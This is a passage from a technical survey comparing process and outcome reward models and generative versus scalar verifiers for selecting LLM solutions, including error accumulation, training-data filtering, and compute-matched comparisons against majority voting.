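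The proof for PRMs multiplies the step probabilities to get the solution's probability. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each step adds its own error, and the variance of the sum grows with the number of steps. If $\sigma^2 - 2k\rho$ is 0.03, the expected squared error in the log probability is at least 0.3 for 10 steps and 1.5 for 50. The probability estimate is then typically off by a factor of at least 1.7 for 10 steps and 3.4 for 50.

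These assumptions do not match the experiments. The discriminative PRM takes the minimum of the step scores instead of their product, so its error is not a sum over steps and the bound does not apply. The generative PRM's score is the probability of "Yes" at the end of its check, which is not a product of step scores either. The proof also assumes that a correct final step means all the earlier steps were correct, which rules out the recoveries that Lee and colleagues give as their first cause. The ORM's error stays bounded because the proof assumes its random error does not grow with length, but a verifier that reads 50 steps at once may well make more mistakes than one that reads 10.

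The simpler argument about false alarms does apply to the minimum. The minimum exceeds a threshold of 0.5 only when every step score does. But the harm in best-of-N selection is smaller than the pass rates suggest, because the system chooses among solutions to the same problem. If they are about equally long, false alarms are about equally likely in each.

The choice between the product and the minimum of the step scores made less than half a point of difference with 16 solutions from any of the five generators. Using only the last step's score, which avoids accumulation, lowered the average from 65.4% to 64.5%. This suggests that accumulation was not the discriminative PRM's main problem, although its training stops at the first error, so it never learned to score later steps.

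When Lee and colleagues grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by length, from one or two steps up to 14–162, both PRMs fell behind the ORMs on the longer ones. They also correlated the average solution length in each subject with each verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.40 for the generative ORM and 0.32 for the discriminative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 could easily be chance, so only the generative PRM's result stands out.

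### Long traces lost in filtering

The third cause applies only to the generative PRM. Its training checks must agree with the labels at every step up to the first error, so disagreement is more likely on a long trace. The filter kept 28.0% of the checks for the generative PRM and 51.1% for the generative ORM. In engineering, which has many long solutions, it kept 13.5% and 37.0%, respectively.

The generative PRM was therefore trained mostly on short traces and tested on longer ones. Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps the training lengths would have to shift to match the test lengths. The distance was 0.2 steps before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM, reaching 12.7 for the latter in engineering. The generative PRM's gains tended to be smaller in subjects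 with a larger mismatch (a correlation of −0.63), while the other three verifiers showed no such pattern.

Solutions to engineering problems may also be hard to judge for other reasons, so the correlation does not show that filtering caused the problem. Lee and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch in two ways. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash let 44.0% of the checks through but slightly increased the mismatch. A looser filter, which accepted a check of a wrong solution even if it named a different step from the label, let 45.5% through and cut the mismatch by about a third. Each raised the generative PRM's accuracy from 64.3% to only 64.8%, still well below the generative ORM's 70.0%.

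Other differences between the generative PRM and the generative ORM may therefore matter more. The PRM trains on solutions cut off at the first error but judges complete ones in the test. Its labels also depend on Llama-3.1-70B's judgement, whereas the ORM's labels come from an answer key that is nearly always right.

### Noisy labels and single-subject training

Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K to see how much bad labels matter. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label, then tested the PRMs on GSM8K. The discriminative PRM's performance dropped steeply as the noise increased, while the generative PRM was much less affected. They suggest that random noise can keep a model from memorising its training data. If the labels were flipped before filtering, a simpler explanation may be that the filter removed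 many of the bad ones, because QwQ-32B's checks would have disagreed with them.

A labelling model's mistakes are systematic, however. It may reject the same unusual but valid argument every time, and a PRM can learn to do the same. The relabelling experiment gives a rough idea of how much real labelling errors reduce accuracy on MMLU-Pro. With Gemini's labels, the discriminative PRM's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%.

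Lee and colleagues also trained separate verifiers for each subject, using only that subject's data. Some of these sets were small, with 81 questions in history and 110 in computer science. Both discriminative verifiers did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, and the ORM lost slightly more than the PRM. The generative verifiers lost little, and in some subjects they improved. Small training sets were also enough for ThinkPRM, probably for the same reason, which is that a written check contains far more information than a label. The checks here came from QwQ-32B, a larger model than any of the backbones. The discriminative verifiers had no access to them, so some of the generative ORM's lead may come from QwQ-32B.

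### Limits of the comparison

Lee and colleagues recommend the discriminative PRM for short traces with clean labels when speed matters, and the generative ORM for long traces or mixed subjects when there is enough compute. They list several limits on these conclusions. All four verifiers had only supervised training. In the StepWiser experiments, written step judgements helped the smaller model only after reinforcement learning.

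Lee and colleagues also used LoRA to train the verifiers instead of updating all the backbone's weights. They expect the same ranking with full training but lacked the compute to test it.

In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues also warned that the results might not extend to open-ended writing, because every task had an answer that a program could check. The revised version drops this warning, although its tests still depend on answer keys. The questions are also multiple-choice, and a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time, so some solutions with poor reasoning count as correct in both the ORMs' training and the test.

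The study tests only one recipe for each kind of verifier, and other PRMs have done well outside mathematics. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains a step scorer to judge whether each step follows coherently from its context instead of whether it is correct in isolation, and reports consistent gains in non-mathematical subjects. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026) that PRMs trained on mathematics selected programs about as well as PRMs trained on code.

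## Scalar and written verification at equal computing cost

In the comparison across 14 subjects, the most accurate verifier was also about 114 times slower than the discriminative ones. Tests that give every verifier the same number of solutions don't account for the extra compute a judge uses to write critiques, even though that compute could instead produce more solutions. Two studies from 2025 did account for it, and both found that written verification is worth the extra compute only when the total compute budget is large. The results from 2026 mostly agree, though some judges now use less compute because they write less or check only some cases.

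### What a check costs

A language model with $P$ parameters does roughly $2P$ arithmetic operations for every token, whether it reads the token or writes it. A verifier that reads $T_{\text{read}}$ tokens and writes $T_{\text{write}}$ tokens therefore needs about

$$F \approx 2P\,(T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{write}})$$

operations. A scalar verifier writes nothing, while a generative one may write thousands of tokens per solution. Writing also takes longer than the operation count suggests. A model can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once, but it has to write a critique one token at a time.

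Singhi and colleagues measure cost in units of one written solution. If the same model solves and verifies, and a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $N$ solutions with $M$ checks each cost

$$C = N(1 + \lambda M)$$

When checks and solutions are equally long, this reduces to the $N(1+M)$ given in the GenRM section. Singhi and colleagues allowed their fine-tuned verifiers twice as many tokens as the solver, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute. With the compute needed to generate and verify eight solutions, a system could instead generate 520 solutions and take a majority vote.

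### How much compute it takes to match a vote

The written verifier matched the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute used to check those solutions, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. The table gives compute relative to the amount voting used to reach its best accuracy.

| Model used as solver and verifier | Test | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain over voting |
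|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA-Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 8×" comes from the first row. The Qwen verifier needed far more compute to beat voting, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B needed the least.

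Verification eventually outperforms voting because voting stops improving. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, when more samples no longer changed the most common answer. The verifier helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where it raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting.

Even at large budgets, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution as compute increases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. Ten times the budget therefore means generating about 3.7 times as many solutions and checking each one about 2.5 times as often.

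Singhi and colleagues selected the solution with the highest average score and ignored how many other solutions agreed with it. A system that also used this agreement might have needed less compute to beat the vote.

### Combining scores with votes

The weighted vote described in the first section adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, proposed a different hybrid called pessimistic verification. It averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger when fewer solutions support the answer. For a scalar verifier, the rule is

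$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \left( \bar{r}_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1} \right)$$

where $n_a$ is the number of solutions with answer $a$, $\bar{r}_a$ is their average score and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0$ only the average score counts, and with a very large $\alpha$ the rule becomes majority voting. For a judge that checks each solution $M$ times, the penalty is $\alpha \ln(NM)/(n_a M + 1)$, which shrinks as the checks accumulate.

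Suppose a scorer rates ten solutions to the notebook problem, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Sum of scores | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.11 |
| 41 (correct) | 4 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 0.47 |
| 36 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Majority voting picks 39. If no other solution scores above 0.90, best-of-N picks 36, which leaves out the delivery charge. Both hybrids pick 41.

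The hybrids can also pick different answers. If 20 solutions gave the answer 39 with an average score of 0.20 and four gave 41 with an average score of 0.70, the weighted vote would pick 39, by 4.0 to 2.8. Pessimistic verification would pick 41, by 0.38 to 0.12.

### A small scorer against Heimdall on AIME 2025

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested both hybrids with a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar verifier. They trained it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using 11,420 problems with solutions from ten reasoning models. The verifier reads only the solver's final write-up. Every selection rule became less accurate when the verifier was also given the thinking that preceded the write-up, much as Li and Zhu found with HSRM.

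The solver was the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The table shows its accuracy when each rule chose among 32 solutions.

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
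| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the scorer did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests, but both hybrids beat voting on all four tests. On AIME 2025, the best hybrid gained 2.5 percentage points, equivalent to less than one of the 30 problems. The published error margins of about half a point cover only the random choice of solutions, not the choice of problems.

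The written judge in the comparison was Heimdall, which Shi and Jin trained by reinforcement learning to decide whether a solution's final answer is correct. They built it from the same 32-billion-parameter model as the solver. They left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because a judge could judge those solutions correctly by guessing from the problem's difficulty. Training raised Heimdall's accuracy in judging AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%.

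| Work for 32 solutions | Operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the 1.5B verifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| One Heimdall check of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Two Heimdall checks of each | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

Scoring adds 2% to the operations needed to write the solutions, and one round of Heimdall checks adds over 150%. With equal limits on total operations, the scalar hybrids led Heimdall by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. Heimdall also used pessimistic verification, so the hybrids' advantage does not come from voting.

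The scalar hybrids' largest lead over Heimdall, 15.3 points, came when Montgomery and colleagues limited both methods to 13.8 minutes. By their own timings, that is about enough to write one or two solutions and have Heimdall check each twice, whereas the scalar hybrids had about 16 solutions to choose from. Heimdall had almost nothing to choose between, so the gap is weak evidence about the quality of its judgement. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four solutions with two checks each, the lead fell to 2.8 points.

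With two checks per solution, Heimdall began to outperform the scalar hybrids at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes. That much computation is enough for about 35 scored solutions or about nine that Heimdall checks twice. With only one check per solution, Heimdall performed worse than the hybrids at every sample size up to 128.

Far above the threshold, written verification has a large advantage. Shi and Jin generated 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem and had Heimdall check each solution 64 times. Accuracy reached 83.3%, while majority voting levelled off at 70% and a perfect selector would have reached 93.3%. This took 256 × 65 = 16,640 generations per problem.

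### Results from 2026

A newer comparison also did not establish that written checking is better than voting. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of justified steps, has language models judge the steps, and then either certifies the answer or declines to. On 100 GPQA questions, verification used an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one solution. The researchers therefore compared the system with a vote over eight solutions that gave an answer only when enough of them agreed.

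Both methods answered 35% of the questions. The certified answers were correct 87.6% of the time and the voted answers 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 percentage points. A vote over 30 solutions answered 41% of the questions with 92.7% accuracy, but it used 57% more tokens than the verifier, counting both input and output.

The system also uses compute on problems that fail for reasons unrelated to judging. In a diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 problems that finished never reached a judge because the system could not rewrite the answer in the required form.

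Some judges can work with much shorter outputs. Gong and Chen (2026), in *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, studied a 2-billion-parameter verifier that lists unsupported claims in coding agents' reports. The start of its output shows whether the list is empty, so the system can read the verdict there and stop. This cut the computing time by 85% with essentially the same F1 score (83.43, against 83.41 for the full output). The shortcut works because this verifier's verdict comes before its description of the error. GenRM and Heimdall generate their reasoning first, so stopping them at the start would remove the reasoning that their verdicts depend on.

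Other systems save compute by checking selectively:

- *ReSolve* (2026) calls its judge only when the candidate solutions disagree. It solved 97 problems, as many as when the judge checked every problem, and used 54% fewer tokens for judging. The saving was only about 6.2% of the total, because writing the solutions cost far more than judging them. The solutions agreed on a wrong answer to 12 problems, and the extra checks did not correct any of these.
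- *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary test with a coding agent. Checking every step solved 76.0% of the tasks at 2.32 times the cost of no checking. Checking only the 4% of steps where the agent was closing out its work solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Checks at regular intervals did not give the same benefit.
- *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) filters unfinished solutions before they reach the verifier. On MATH-500 one version of the method reached 51.8% accuracy with 54 verifier calls per problem, compared with 45.0% for 64 calls without the filter.

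These results show that written verification can use less compute, but not that it beats a scalar hybrid given the same compute. That compute could also go to a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that selective checking used less compute than constant checking and changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but that giving the solver a larger token limit was a strong alternative. For video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that verification did not help, and sometimes hurt, when voting among the candidate answers was already close to the best result those candidates allowed. In some other cases, having the verifier answer the question itself was more accurate and used less compute.

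*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) treats the two kinds of verifier as parts of one system, which uses low-compute scores to select candidates for a check that takes more compute. Its analysis assumes that this check can certify a correct answer, which written judges cannot guarantee.

### When the scorer is larger than the solver

Heimdall needed about 76 times as many operations as the scorer for one round of checks, but it also has about 21 times as many parameters, so its size accounts for more of the gap than its writing. A 32-billion-parameter scorer reading the same text would need roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations for 32 solutions, over 40% of the number needed to write them. It would still be much faster than a judge because it would not have to write. Montgomery and colleagues did not compare a scorer and a judge of the same size, so their result supports small scorers in particular.

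A large scorer can use more compute than the solver it checks. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter scorer with a 1.5-billion-parameter solver. The last column shows the average result across MATH and four other tests of mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Selection rule | Operations per MATH problem | MATH | Average of five tests |
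|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 5 | 9.1 × 10¹² | 75.2% | 53.0% |
| Weighted vote over 5 | 52.0 × 10¹² | 78.0% | 54.5% |
| Majority vote over 25 | 44.6 × 10¹² | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote over 25 | 253.1 × 10¹² | 80.5% | 59.4% |

Scoring five solutions took more compute than writing 20 extra ones. On MATH, which resembles the scorer's training data, the five scored solutions still gave higher accuracy than a plain vote over 25, but the plain vote did better on average across the five tests.

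### Tasks without an answer to vote on

Both 2025 studies used questions with short final answers. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can easily count how many solutions agree. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little in common, and Shi and Jin point out that their grouping rule does not work for proofs. Without the vote, the scalar verifier loses the part of the hybrid that made it competitive. Heimdall can still judge proofs, although its training included only problems with explicit answers. In a small test of ten proofs, it accepted both valid ones and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones.

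Voting also loses its advantage in compute when the task is to find a faulty step in one solution. Sampling more solutions may show that the answer is wrong, but not where the reasoning failed. The scorer that Montgomery and colleagues trained cannot locate the step either, and a discriminative PRM can locate it but cannot explain the error.

A correct answer can also hide faulty reasoning. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified chains of reasoning to an outside language model without the answer key. In 25 cases, it rejected the reasoning although the answer was right. A vote over answers would not have flagged these cases. No person checked the rejections, so some may be mistakes.

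For this kind of work, the useful comparison is between different ways of writing checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared a vote over 1 to 64 verdicts with a method that proposes specific errors and then validates each one. With the same number of tokens and the same limit on rejecting correct solutions, the second method caught at least as many flawed solutions as the vote at every budget shown.
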